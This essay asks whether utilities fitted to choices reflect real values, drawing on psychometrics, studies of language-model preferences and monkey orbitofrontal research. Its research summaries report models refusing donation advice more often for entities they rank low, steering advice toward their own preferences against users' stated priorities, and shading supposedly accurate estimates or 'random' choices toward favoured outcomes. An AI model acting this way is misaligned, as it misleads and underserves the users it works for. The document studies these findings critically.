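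A good statistical fit does not establish which of these models is right. In the Rasch model, a standard tool of educational testing, the probability that a person with ability θ correctly answers a question of difficulty β is σ(θ − β). Reward models use the same formula to predict preferences, with two scores in place of ability and difficulty. The Rasch model is reflective, but Borsboom notes that it is statistically equivalent to a network in which every variable affects every other equally strongly.

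Borsboom and colleagues cite a demonstration in which people tossed coins instead of answering questions, and the results fit the Rasch model perfectly. We would see the same pattern if everyone had the same ability and every question had a difficulty equal to it. Borsboom and colleagues also point out that a model with five continuous factors, like the five traits in a popular theory of personality, implies the same correlations as a model with six distinct types of people.

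If a latent variable is a common cause, it should account for every systematic difference in the observations. Measurement invariance is the requirement that people with the same θ have the same chance of each response, whatever group they belong to or treatment they have received:

P(x | θ, v) = P(x | θ)

Here x is the response and v is any such outside factor. Suppose we apply the Rasch model to agents, where θ is how strongly an agent values coins and β is how hard the coin is to reach in a given maze. An agent with θ = 1 reaches the coin 73% of the time in a maze with β = 0. If the coin is behind a door and the agent never encountered doors in training, the effective difficulty might be 2, and the agent would succeed only 27% of the time. Someone who assumed a difficulty of 0 would infer θ = −1 and wrongly conclude that the agent values coins less than agents that know how to use doors.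 Comparing how much different language models value something requires the same check, since models may differ in how they interpret a question.

### The argument for realism

Borsboom and colleagues argue that researchers who use reflective models are committed to the reality of latent variables. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The model contains a latent variable θ, but the data contain only scores. To treat a weighted sum of the scores as an estimate of θ, we need to say what θ is.
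2. θ cannot simply be the weighted sum, as operationalists think.
3. θ cannot simply be a useful fiction, as constructivists think.
4. Therefore θ must be something that exists independently of the test.

For an operationalist, a concept is just the procedure used to measure it, so different procedures define different concepts. On this view, if a test has questions a, b and c, then a and b together would measure one latent variable, and b and c would measure another. An operationalist could not state the hypothesis that all three questions measure the same thing, although a one-factor model is meant to test it. Similarly, the reward inferred from a network's choices about money and the reward inferred from its choices about time would be different by definition, so we could not ask whether both are estimates of a single reward.

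There are several arguments against constructivism. One is that if latent variables are fictions, there seems to be no reason to treat a trait such as dominance as producing the answers to a questionnaire rather than summarizing them. Another is that when we conclude from a test that John is more intelligent than Jane, the theory behind the test gives the probability that we are mistaken, but we can be mistaken only if there is a fact about which of them is more intelligent.

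The third part is that a model's truth must involve more than its fit to the data, contrary to what a constructivist may say. A model with one latent variable and a model with two correlated ones can fit the same data equally well. If truth were only fit, assuming that either model is true would amount to assuming that the other is. We could then estimate the correlation between two latent variables while assuming that there is only one, which makes little sense.

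These objections show that constructivists must explain what they are estimating, but they do not rule out such an explanation. Borsboom and colleagues concede that realism, though the natural interpretation of these methods, may not be the only one. They also do not claim that a latent variable exists whenever a model fits. Its existence is an assumption of the model, and the assumption may be false.

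The same argument applies to a reward fitted to a network's choices. Researchers who call it an estimate of the network's true reward, with a margin of error, assume that the network has one. They can avoid this assumption by calling it a summary of the choices, but then any failure to predict a choice is a flaw in the summary, not an error by the network.

### Differences between people and causes within a person

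Borsboom and colleagues think that latent variables, if they are real, cause differences in scores. But the usual models compare people at a single point in time. They can support the claim that one group scores higher than another because it is more intelligent, but not the claim that Einstein's intelligence caused him to answer a question correctly.

Borsboom and colleagues imagine Einstein continuing the series 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8. He keeps the numbers in working memory, tries a few rules, notices that each number is the sum of the previous two, and writes 13. Intelligence is not one of these steps. Two people with the same level of intelligence may also fail a question for different reasons, such as trouble remembering patterns or trouble rotating shapes in their minds.

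For height, a change in one person has the same effect as a difference between people. If Einstein wears platform shoes, he can reach the same shelf as a taller man. Nobody had shown that this holds for intelligence, and we cannot assume it does. In one set of simulations, researchers gave each person a different structure, with one factor for some people, two for others, and so on. A model with only one or two factors still fitted the differences between people at a single time very well, even when most people did not have that structure.

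The same problem arises when researchers compare many language models. Suppose one factor accounts for most of the differences between 100 models in how cautious their answers are. This could be because some developers put more effort into every kind of safety training. The factor would then describe differences across the collection, without showing that any single model contains a variable for caution that affects its answers. Different models might be cautious for different reasons.

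Some inferred rewards do not depend on such comparisons. Brown and Young fitted scores to each agent's own choices, so the scores describe a regularity within a single agent. Many overlapping heuristics could still produce that regularity.

Networks also allow a test that psychologists can only imagine. If 70% of people with John's level of intelligence answer a question correctly, John might have a 70% chance of getting it right, or 70% of these people might always get it right and the rest always get it wrong. To find out, we would have to ask John the same question many times and erase his memory after each attempt. We can do this with a network by restarting it. We can also vary the prompt, or compare saved versions from the same training run, to see whether changes within one network follow the same pattern as differences between networks.

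### Prediction, manipulation and validity

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen holds that accepting a scientific theory requires believing only that it is empirically adequate, or fits what we can observe. In *Methodological empiricism and the choice of measurement models in social sciences*, Peterson uses this view to answer the argument for realism. He argues that researchers can choose a reflective model because it offers an explanation of people's answers, test whether it fits, and remain agnostic about whether the latent variable exists. The philosopher Brian Hood had argued that they must at least think evidence could justify believing in the variable, but Peterson thinks even this is unnecessary.

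Peterson's main argument is that incompatible models often fit the same data. In one example, 1,200 people answered 12 questions about their needs for autonomy, competence and good relationships at work. A three-factor model using all 12 questions fitted acceptably on four standard measures, and so did a three-factor model using only six of them. If good fit justified believing a model is true, Peterson argues, we would be justified in believing both, although they contradict each other. We can still justifiably believe that both fit the data.

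The example is not very convincing, because if the larger model is true, a three-factor model of the six remaining questions is also true. Spearman's and Thomson's models are a better example, because only Spearman's includes a general cause, so they can't both be true. A realist can still say that when evidence supports two rivals equally, we should believe neither yet but keep asking which is true.

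An empiricist can treat "this network has a reward function" only as a good model of the network's behaviour. This position is consistent and close to the predictive reading. But it is harder to defend for networks than for people, because we can record everything that happens inside a network. A theory that has to fit all these records cannot attribute a stored reward to both the planning network and the lookup network.

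Ian Hacking, a philosopher of science, proposed a different standard in *Representing and Intervening* (1983). He became convinced that electrons are real when he learned that physicists searching for quarks sprayed electrons onto a metal ball to change its charge. He thought that using electrons as a tool to study something else gave a better reason to believe in them than the success of any theory about them. Borsboom and colleagues think few latent variables in psychology could meet such a standard.

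A reward inside a network could meet this standard if researchers could locate the quantity, set it to a chosen value and use it to produce new behaviour that they had predicted. This is a realistic aim because networks are much easier to manipulate than brains. But success would not be enough if the researchers had slightly changed thousands of heuristics at once, as in the example with the bonds. It also would not show that the quantity ranks outcomes.

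In 2004 Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden proposed defining a test as valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. A mercury thermometer is a valid measure of temperature because heat makes the mercury expand. In a later chapter, Borsboom explains that tests of working memory may also qualify, because remembering different series of numbers while doing another task plausibly depends on the same limited capacity.

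Borsboom admits in that chapter that he could not make this approach work for more abstract attributes, such as general intelligence and neuroticism. He could not find a believable account of how general intelligence causes someone's answer to the question "Who wrote the Iliad?" This is one reason he turned to network models. A claim that a language model's reward function causes its answers needs the same kind of account. We can give one for MuZero, because its search uses the network's predicted values to choose a move.

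We can apply the definition to the corridor by treating a network's moves as a test of how much it values cell 5. The test is valid for the planning network, because the worth it stores for cell 5 affects its moves, but not for the lookup network, which stores no such worth. The direction network's moves validly measure the direction it stores, not a reward.

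## Utility functions fitted to language models' choices

Researchers can ask a language model to choose between pairs of outcomes and fit a utility function to its choices, as economists do with people. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) makes the best-known claim based on this method, which is that language models have value systems that nobody deliberately gave them, and that these become more coherent as models grow. Most of the paper's evidence is about how well a utility function fits the models' choices, with a smaller part about what happens inside the models.

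### From forced choices to utilities

Mazeika and colleagues used 500 short descriptions of outcomes, ranging from minor ones, such as receiving a kayak, to momentous ones, such as an asteroid devastating the Earth. They showed a model two outcomes labelled A and B, asked which it would prefer, and told it to reply with only the letter. In most experiments they asked each question ten times and swapped the order of the outcomes. The share of answers for each outcome gives the probability that the model picks it.

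To turn these probabilities into utilities, they used a model that goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone. It assumes that the utility of an outcome varies from one occasion to the next and follows a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with mean μ and variance v. On each occasion, the system draws a utility for each outcome and picks the outcome with the higher one. The difference between two independent Gaussian draws is also Gaussian, which gives

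P(x preferred to y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(v(x) + v(y)) )

Here Φ(z) is a probability, not a potential. It is the chance that a draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1 falls below z.

Suppose a parrot, a horse and a car have mean utilities of 0, 1 and 2, each with a variance of 0.5. The square root of the summed variances is then 1 for every pair. The system picks the horse over the parrot with probability Φ(1), or 84%, and the car over the horse equally often. It picks the car over the parrot with probability Φ(2), or 98%. The zero and unit of the scale are conventions, as with other utilities.

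A good fit is informative because the utility function has few parameters compared with the number of choices it has to match. 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, but the function has only 1,000 parameters, a mean and a variance for each outcome. Mazeika and colleagues asked about only some of the pairs. They fitted the utilities repeatedly, and after each round they asked mostly about outcomes that had close utilities or few comparisons so far.

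### Fit and internals

Mazeika and colleagues tested 23 models of very different sizes for cycles like the one with the apple, the banana and the cherry. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of randomly chosen triples formed a cycle. Random answers would produce cycles in 25% of triples, because two of the eight possible outcomes of three comparisons are cycles. The fitted utilities also predicted held-out choices better in larger models.

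In larger models, the utility of a gamble was also closer to the average utility of its prizes, weighted by their probabilities. Mazeika and colleagues also wrote 20 scenarios in which two starting situations could each lead to two endings. In larger models, the utility of a starting situation was closer to what a value function would assign if only the endings gave reward. Such a value function values a starting situation for the endings it can lead to, as cell 4 in the corridor is valuable because it leads to cell 5. The match was poor when the researchers calculated the value function from unrealistic probabilities, such as hard work making a promotion less likely. But these results only describe the models' answers, and a model could also give such answers because it learned from ordinary text that people speak well of whatever tends to end well.

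They also asked the models open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum. The largest models chose the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

Mazeika and colleagues trained linear probes on the models' activations, the numbers a network computes while processing a text. The probes are simple models that predict the mean and variance of an outcome's utility from the activations its description produces. In larger language models, the probes predicted choices almost as well as the fitted utilities did. Mazeika and colleagues call this direct evidence of utility representations. The result shows that the activations contain information about the ranking, but not that the model uses this information to choose.

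In another experiment, called utility control, the researchers tried to replace a model's utilities with those of a simulated citizens' assembly. For each question, Llama 3.3 70B simulated six citizens, with profiles drawn from US census data, who each voted for one of two outcomes. The researchers then fine-tuned a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, so that its probabilities of answering A or B matched the shares of the vote. Its agreement with the assembly's majority on held-out questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. Most of these questions were new pairings of outcomes already seen in training, since each of the 373 outcomes appeared in about 68 questions on average. The model's answers about US policies also became less politically one-sided, so the training had some wider effect.

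Despite its name, this experiment trained the model's answers directly rather than finding a utility inside the model and changing it. The lookup network would also change its moves if someone rewrote its entries.

| Result in *Utility Engineering* | What the researchers measured | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Few cycles, accurate predictions of held-out choices | Choices between A and B | Fit |
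| Sensible utilities for gambles and starting situations | Choices between A and B | Fit |
| Free answers often name the highest-utility option | Written answers | Prediction of other answers |
| Probes predict utilities | Activations | Internals, but not whether the model uses them |
| Fine-tuning changes the ranking | Choices before and after training | Behaviour |

Fitted utilities change with the character a model is told to play, which complicates the claim that they are the model's own. Mazeika and colleagues told Llama 3.3 70B that it was a particular politician and fitted utilities to its answers, repeating this for more than 30 politicians and party averages. The utilities of the simulated Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez correlated at 0.98, and those of the simulated Sanders and Donald Trump at only 0.13. The network's weights were the same every time, so a fitted utility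 function describes a network under a particular prompt. If the network contains machinery for ranking outcomes, that machinery seems to take a character as an input and to work for many characters. One can still reasonably argue that the default assistant matters most, because that is what people use.

### Order, wording and agreement

A measure is reliable if it gives similar results when someone repeats it or changes details that should not matter. Fitted utilities tend to stay similar under simple repetition. In the essay *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, utilities fitted to a model's choices between tasks in three repeat runs correlated at 0.94 with the original ones.

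The order of the options is a bigger problem. When GPT-4o had no clear preference in the forced choices, it often picked A whichever outcome came first, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favoured B. Mazeika and colleagues argue that this is how models express indifference when they have to give a letter. GPT-4o answered A in both orders when the choice was between a car and $3,000. It consistently picked the money when the sum was $10,000 and the car when it was $1,000. Averaging over both orders counts "always A" as a 50% preference for each outcome, and this made the utilities fit much better.

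A bias towards the label A would produce the same results. If the label adds a fixed bonus to an option's utility, the model will pick A in both orders whenever the two options' utilities differ by less than the bonus. Averaging over the two orders would cancel the bonus, so it would also improve the fit. We therefore can't tell from these data whether GPT-4o was indifferent between the car and $3,000 or had a weak preference that the bias hid. Under either explanation, the model would still choose an option it strongly prefers when the order is swapped.

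*GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) reviews many studies of bias toward an option's position or label. In one experiment by Brucks and Toubia, GPT-4 chose the option in the same position up to 92% of the time. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found a preference for the option labelled A across 43 models. After they corrected for order and labels, the models' answers to survey questions looked increasingly random.

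Wording can matter as much as order. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027), a review of psychological research on language models, describes an experiment by Oh and Demberg on moral dilemmas in which changing the labels from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of the models' moral preferences. Mazeika and colleagues, by contrast, found that the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini correlated strongly across seven languages, several sets of labels, different phrasings and added typing errors. The utilities also remained stable when the questions followed long software engineering logs.

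These findings are compatible because a correlation over hundreds of outcomes, from a kayak to an asteroid, mostly reflects the large differences. It can stay high even when many close choices flip, and moral dilemmas are designed to be close choices. The broad ranking is therefore more trustworthy than any single comparison between similar outcomes.

Conclusions that depend on exact utilities need more caution still. Mazeika and colleagues report that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. They did not ask for this rate. They fitted a curve to the utility of saving N people from each country,

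U(N) = a ln N + b

and calculated which numbers of people had equal utility. If two countries have the same a, the exchange rate is exp((b₂ − b₁)/a). Suppose a is 0.3 and the difference in b is 0.69. With variances of 0.5, the model would then pick one life over the other about three times in four when the numbers are equal, but the exchange rate would be ten to one. A moderate preference can become an extreme rate because the curve is flat.

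Questionnaires have a different problem, which is that models can agree with whatever an item says. In a 2025 study by Sühr and colleagues, cited by Lin, models could agree with both "I am an extrovert" and "I am an introvert". Psychologists include reversed items to detect this. On a scale from 1 to 5, a model that answers 4 to both items gets a 4 for the first and, after reversal, a 2 for the second. Its average of 3 looks like moderate extroversion, although neither answer expressed that. If every item described an extrovert, the same tendency would make the model look extroverted. Forced choices avoid this problem because a model cannot agree with both options, but the order and labels of the options can affect its choice.

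Different formats may also measure different things. Didenko and colleagues cite a study that compared the values models expressed in a questionnaire with those in their free-text responses to situations. The median rank correlation across 14 model configurations was 0.04. Didenko and colleagues' own benchmark used only forced choices. Changing the topic or the model's role could still shift scores by more than 20% of the scale, although the models kept roughly the same rank order.

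### Coherence when there is no true answer

Economists have long had to judge survey answers that no market price can confirm, such as what cleaner rivers are worth to a household. In *Validity Without Ground Truth*, Alexander and Kling (2026) argue that the tests economists developed for these stated-preference surveys also suit language models. Theoretical validity requires answers to respond to what should matter. For example, fewer people should support a policy as its price rises, and a large improvement should be worth at least as much as a smaller one it includes. Economists also check convergent validity, by asking for the same value in different ways, and criterion validity, by comparing what people say with something closer to the truth, such as what they actually pay.

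Alexander and Kling gave six models a published survey on water quality. Each model advised a household on whether to vote for a policy at annual taxes between $20 and $3,000. In the first round, with a household income of $75,000, Claude Haiku 4.5 recommended voting yes in all 600 trials, at every tax level. But when asked for the highest acceptable tax for a household with a higher income, it gave median answers between $575 and $1,650. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra did much better. Their support fell to 0% and 8%, respectively, at the highest tax, and they passed every theoretical test that Alexander and Kling could score. However, their valuations were about four and six times as high, respectively, as those of the original survey's respondents.

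These tests are useful because models can fail them. If a model votes yes at every price, its votes do not reveal how much it values clean water. But passing the tests shows only that the answers are coherent. Alexander and Kling point out that a model could pass with a rule of thumb, such as a fixed share of income, reduced for more distant rivers.

Coherent choices imply little about values. *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026) includes a control experiment in which language models put a list of names in alphabetical order almost perfectly. If someone asked the same models which of two names comes first, the answers would contain hardly any cycles. A Thurstonian model would fit them very well and assign the highest utilities to names that begin with A. This fit would show that the answers follow a stable order, not that the models value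 the letter A. A good fit to answers about preferences likewise shows only that those answers follow a stable order.

The order could have several sources. A model might estimate how good each outcome is and compare the estimates. It might reproduce how favourably people write about each outcome. Or it might add up many separate associations, for instance with children, money and danger, much as a test score in Thomson's model adds up many bonds. In all three cases, each outcome gets a score that does not depend on the alternative, so the choices are transitive. Even if the model estimates how good outcomes are, it might do so only when asked to compare them.

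### From preferences to conduct

A language model's stated preferences have something like criterion validity if they match what it does when the task is not to state a preference. Slama and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, tested this with five unnamed frontier models. They first asked each model to choose between pairs drawn from 72 entities that could receive donations, presenting each of the 2,556 possible pairs five times. They also asked each model to rank 36 of the entities directly. In every model, this ranking correlated at 0.91 to 0.92 with the ranking from the pairwise choices.

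In separate conversations, a simulated user then asked for advice or help. The researchers kept the models' reasoning to a minimum.

| Behaviour | Relation to the model's own ranking |
|---|---|
| Advice on which of two entities to donate to | Correlations of 0.94 to 0.98 in all five models |
| Advice on dividing $100,000 | Correlations of 0.80 to 0.91 in all five |
| Refusing to give donation advice | More refusals for less preferred entities in all five (0.57 to 0.83) |
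| Accuracy on yes-or-no questions about a passage, with correct answers earning a donation | Slightly higher for preferred entities in two models, the reverse in one, no relation in two |
| Success on agentic tasks (research and hacking challenges), with success earning a donation | No significant difference in any model |

The results for advice are strong, but asking which entity a user should donate to is close to asking which entity the model prefers. The prompt also described the decision as subjective, which may have encouraged the models to use their own preferences. When Slama and colleagues later described simulated users whose priorities matched or conflicted with the model's preferences, the advice still followed the model's preferences. The refusals are more surprising because nobody asked the models to express a preference by refusing. But the ranking may not cause the advice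 or the refusals, since favourable text about an entity could produce all three. Slama and colleagues say that their correlations do not establish causation.

The effects on accuracy were tiny. The model with the clearest effect answered 88.9% of the questions correctly for its least preferred entities and 89.5% for its most preferred ones. The agentic tests compared only the five most and five least preferred entities on 69 tasks, so they could have missed an effect of this size.

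Fitted preferences also transfer imperfectly to economic games. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) fitted preferences to models' answers and used them to predict choices in the final round of each game. A final round has no later moves to plan for, so a wrong assumption about the model's foresight or discounting cannot explain a failed prediction. The predicted and actual outcomes still differed, most consistently in how much money the model won for itself.

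The essay *Do LLMs Have Desires?* argues that we show we value one thing over another by working harder for it, and that a choice between two options gives a model no opportunity to work harder for either. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, designed an experiment that gives models this opportunity. They tested seven models: DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini, GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.5, MiMo V2.5 Pro, Qwen3.5 9B and Qwen3.6 Plus. They first fitted Thurstonian utilities to each model's choices about religions, animals, countries and policies, and these utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average.

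Each model then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical incidents and translations from Chinese. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's text won. In one version the outcome came from the top third of that model's own ranking, and in the other from the bottom third. Three language models judged which text was better in each of the 8,400 pairs, without seeing the promised outcome. Zhou and Ackerman also compared other pairs of prompts to check that the models could vary the quality of their work and that the judges could detect the difference.

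| First prompt compared with second | How often the first text won | Clear wins for the first prompt, out of 28 combinations of model and task |
|---|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome or low-ranked outcome | 51.2% | 0 |
| Added plea for good work or none | 76.8% | 25 |
| "World-class" writer or "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 10 |
| Harmful outcome or no outcome | 40.5% | – |

The 95% confidence interval for the first row runs from 48.7% to 53.6%, so any average effect of the ranking is small. Larger differences in utility did not produce larger differences in quality. Letting the models reason before they wrote essays made no difference either. Pleading with the models improved their work, so they were capable of doing better, but promising them a preferred outcome did not improve it.

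This is good evidence that these rankings did not act as incentives for these tasks, but it is less clear that they never would. In three of the four domains, the outcomes were lives saved, so even the low-ranked ones were good. The harmful outcomes did make the models' work worse, but Zhou and Ackerman chose these themselves as causes that developers probably train models to oppose, so the result does not show whether each model's own ranking predicts the decline. One could test this by including harmful outcomes in the forced choices and checking whether each model's work gets worst for the outcomes it ranks lowest.

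Other experiments have found effects on conduct. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models for accurate estimates of quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user added that a good cause would receive a donation if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold, and a bad cause if it fell on the other. If the causes had no influence, half of the estimates should favour the good one. About 90% did for Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 58% for GPT-5.6. But Betley and colleagues inferred the models' moral values partly from this behaviour, so the experiment does not test a ranking measured beforehand.

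In an experiment on leisure activities, models first rated 100 activities. In new conversations, they then had to choose randomly between two of them for a group of friends. GPT-5.5 tended to pick the activities it had rated highly, with a correlation of 0.82. When it could also look up the exact time and use the digits as a source of randomness, the correlation fell only to 0.53, and the model often decided what the digits would mean after it had seen them. With a coin-flip tool, the correlation was 0.14. The ratings predicted choices that were supposed to be random, though the ratings may partly reflect what the model considers good for the users, since its ratings of user welfare were similar.

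In an exploratory test, Betley and colleagues asked models to send money to various recipients with a tool that always returned an error. Models tended to make more attempts to pay recipients they said they liked. The correlations were 0.62 for Claude Opus 4.8, 0.50 for GPT-5.5 and 0.42 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. With only about 15 recipients, a correlation of 0.5 is barely distinguishable from zero, so this is weak evidence. But it is the kind of result that Zhou and Ackerman looked for and did not find.

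### Why a preference might not affect effort

Someone who thinks that the fitted utilities are real can reply that a model might have preferences and still work equally hard for everyone. Developers train models to do each task well whoever benefits, and Slama and colleagues suggest that this helpfulness training may suppress the effect of preferences on performance. Alternatively, they suggest, the preferences are only associations learned from text, strong enough to produce a consistent ranking but not to change much else.

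Another reply is that a model may have little control over how well it performs. A person who badly wants a prize can concentrate harder, but a language model that answers yes or no without reasoning does about the same amount of computation whatever the stakes, so it may have no way to become more accurate. This plausibly explains the tiny effects on the yes-or-no questions, but not the results on the writing tasks, where pleading improved the work in 25 of 28 combinations. Still, a model that can write better when told to might not do so spontaneously for an outcome it prefers.

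The effects that Betley and colleagues found are consistent with both replies. Models can easily control which activity they pick or how often they retry a payment, and an arbitrary pick seems to harm nobody. But proponents of these replies can attribute any failure to find an effect to suppression or lack of control, so they also need to derive predictions from the replies.

Explicitly telling a model to do better work for the outcomes it ranks higher tests whether the null result is due to the model's limited control over the quality of its work. If the quality still does not vary, the task cannot reveal a preference, and the original null result is little evidence against one. If the quality does vary, limited control cannot explain why the preference had no effect without the instruction.

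Researchers could test whether helpfulness training suppresses favouritism by saving copies of a model throughout that training, fitting utilities to each copy, and repeating the writing competition. If it does, early copies should write better for outcomes they prefer, and this advantage should shrink in later copies while their ranking of outcomes stays coherent. Pleading should still work on every copy, which would rule out a general loss of control. If even the earliest copies with a coherent ranking write equally well for every outcome, there was no favouritism for the training to remove.

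## The dispute over value signals in the brain

Neuroscientists have argued for more than twenty years about whether animals' brains contain values or animals only choose as if their brains did. Their debate is the most developed version of the question about trained networks, because researchers have recorded from single neurons, stimulated them and shut them down while animals made choices. Economists mostly leave the matter open. Milton Friedman compared good decision-makers to a billiards player who makes excellent shots without knowing the geometry that describes them. Neuroeconomists, who study the brain during choice, have generally assumed that neurons represent the values in economists' models.

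Hayden and Niv dispute this assumption in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex* (2021). They use "value" to mean the worth of a single item, such as a drop of juice, on one scale that covers every kind of good. Value in this sense is closer to a reward function than to a value function, which adds up future rewards.

### Neurons that follow subjective value

The best evidence for such values comes from the orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes. In an experiment that Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and a colleague published in 2006, monkeys chose between two juices in varying amounts. If a monkey is equally likely to pick one drop of juice A or three drops of juice B, then a drop of A is worth three drops of B to that monkey. Shi (2021), in *Causal Function and Bias Correlation of the Orbitofrontal Cortex in Economic Choices*, describes the three groups of neurons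 that they found. Offer value cells follow the value of one of the juices on offer, chosen value cells follow the value of whatever the monkey picks, and chosen juice cells signal which juice it picks. With values in drops of B, the cells would signal the following:

| Offer | Choice | Offer value A | Offer value B | Chosen value | Chosen juice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 A or 2 B | A | 3 | 2 | 3 | A |
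| 1 A or 6 B | B | 3 | 6 | 6 | B |
| 2 A or 3 B | A | 6 | 3 | 6 | A |

An offer value cell might only track the number of drops of its juice. The chosen value cells are stronger evidence of a value signal, because they respond equally to six drops of B and two drops of A, which differ in taste and amount but are worth the same to this monkey. The cells' activity did not depend on where the juices appeared on the screen or which eye movement the monkey had to make. In a later experiment with three juices, the response to juice B also stayed the same whether the alternative was A or C.

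Shi acknowledges that these values are circular in one respect, because researchers infer them from choices and then use them to explain choices. The recordings also do not show that the monkey uses the signals to choose. The neurons might track value for some other purpose, or receive the signal from a region that has already made the decision.

### Changing choices with electric current

Shi, Sébastien Ballesta and colleagues therefore stimulated the orbitofrontal cortex while monkeys chose between two juices. Neurons for the two juices are mixed together, so an electrode cannot excite only those for juice A. The researchers instead relied on range adaptation, in which an offer value cell spreads its firing over the range of values offered in that session.

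Suppose the value of juice A varies from 0 to 6 and that of juice B from 0 to 3, and each group of cells raises its firing by up to 10 spikes per second. One extra spike per second then corresponds to an increase in value of 0.6 for A but only 0.3 for B. A current that excites both groups equally should therefore push the monkey towards A. If the ranges are swapped, the same current should push it towards B.

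The experiment showed this effect. Across sessions with a current of 50 microamperes, the shift in choices correlated with the difference between the two ranges, at 0.53 in one monkey and 0.29 in the other. Sometimes the researchers ran two consecutive sessions in which they changed only the ranges and kept the same juices and electrode position. The effect did not depend on the juices or the electrode's position.

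In another experiment, the monkeys saw one offer after the other. A current of at least 100 microamperes during the first offer pushed their choices towards the second. The same current during the second offer pushed them towards the first and made their choices less consistent. Ballesta, Shi and Padoa-Schioppa repeated this with only 5 to 15 microamperes (*Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices*, 2022). Current during the second offer again made choices less consistent, but did not change how much the monkeys valued one juice relative to the other. Current during the first offer did not affect consistency. A monkey can compare the offers only once it has seen both, so the researchers conclude that the region helps with the comparison.

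These experiments come close to Hacking's standard, because the researchers manipulated a signal and changed behaviour in the way they had predicted. They are strong evidence that the activity influences choice, but weaker evidence for a common scale. The prediction about ranges would also hold if each group of cells tracked only the amount of its own juice, and some other process weighed the two amounts against each other.

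It is also unclear how much animals depend on this region. Gardner, Conroy and colleagues (2018), in *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice*, shut down the middle part of the orbitofrontal cortex in rats. They had shut down the outer part in earlier work. Neither procedure changed the rats' choices between goods, although the 2018 one did disrupt another task that depends on the middle part. But in mice, shutting down the region made choices more erratic, and the animals relied more on habits such as repeating their previous choice. Petracca (2022), in *The utility of goods or actions?*, notes that the region does not seem necessary for habitual choices or for choices between a large and a small reward. *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making* (2023) notes that several other regions also carry value signals, and that interfering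 with them changes choices too.

### The case against stored values

Hayden and Niv accept that the activity of many neurons correlates with value, but they deny this shows that the brain routinely computes values and chooses by comparing them.

Hayden and Niv also argue that choices reflect influences other than value, such as a tendency to press the same button again. Experimenters can make people prefer an item by drawing attention to it, without changing what the item is worth. Suppose a neuron fires more for whatever an animal prefers. To show that it represents value and not merely preference, we would need a case in which the two differ and the neuron follows value. But we measure value through preference, so we have no independent way to recognise such a case. Hayden and Niv call this the neuroeconomic relativity problem.

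Hayden and Niv describe the problem as insurmountable, but they also propose a test that would largely get around it. An experimenter shows an animal two cues that each promise 0.1 ml of juice, in a combination it has never seen before, and compares the neurons' response with their response to a single cue that promises 0.2 ml. The responses should match if the neurons represent worth on a common scale, but not if they merely recognise particular cues. Hayden and Niv did not know of anyone who had run this test. A 2019 experiment that Shi describes comes close. Monkeys chose between bundles of two juices, and the activity of some orbitofrontal neurons varied with the combined value of a bundle.

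The dispute also concerns confounds. A valuable option attracts attention, causes arousal and makes movements more vigorous, so a neuron that tracks any of these will also correlate with value. A neuron might also respond to the identity of an option. Suppose it responds differently to each of three juices, for reasons unrelated to their value. The three responses can fall in six orders. One matches the order of the juices' values and another is the exact reverse, so a third of such neurons would seem to rise or fall steadily with value. In the orbitofrontal cortex, some neurons fire more for higher values and others fire less, while most show no relation. But identity alone cannot explain why offer value cells respond more to larger amounts of the same juice.

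A neuron's response to an option can also depend on the alternative. In a 1999 experiment, neurons responded weakly to an option when the alternative was better and strongly to the same option when the alternative was worse. Hayden and Niv think that most findings fit this pattern, despite the three-juice experiment. Such a signal already reflects a comparison, so it cannot be the input to that comparison. *Neurons in the monkey orbitofrontal cortex mediate reward value computation and decision-making* (Setogawa, Mizuhiki and colleagues, 2019) likewise reports that many neurons encode the difference in value between two options once the second appears. This finding fits both Hayden and Niv's view and Padoa-Schioppa's view that the region itself compares values.

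Hayden and Niv also describe ways to choose without a common scale. Someone looking for an apartment might compare two at a time and pick the one that wins on most counts. Suppose that three apartments rank as follows, with 1 the best:

| Apartment | Price | Size | Location |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Y | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Z | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Apartment X beats Y on price and size, Y beats Z on price and location, and Z beats X on size and location. The choices form a cycle, so no utility function fits them. With other apartments, the same method would produce no cycles, and an economist could fit a utility function that the person never used.

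A swarm of bees looking for a new home also chooses without calculating the full value of each site. About 20 features of a site matter, but each scout checks only three or four, and not very accurately. It then returns and signals how good the site seemed. The sites compete for supporters, and support for a site attracts more support. The number of supporters will correlate with a site's value, although no bee has calculated that value.

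These examples show that good choices do not require a common scale, but not that brains lack one. Hayden and Niv think that the brain can calculate values when it needs to, so the dispute is partly about how often it does so. Ballesta and colleagues reply that no causal evidence supports the rival accounts, including the one in which choices involve no explicit comparison of values. This is a fair criticism of those accounts, but it does not by itself show that the brain uses a common scale.

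### Action-value neurons that were not there

Other researchers have looked for action-values in the striatum, a deep brain structure involved in learning from reward. *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered* (Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein, 2018) showed that the usual methods find action-value neurons even where there cannot be any.

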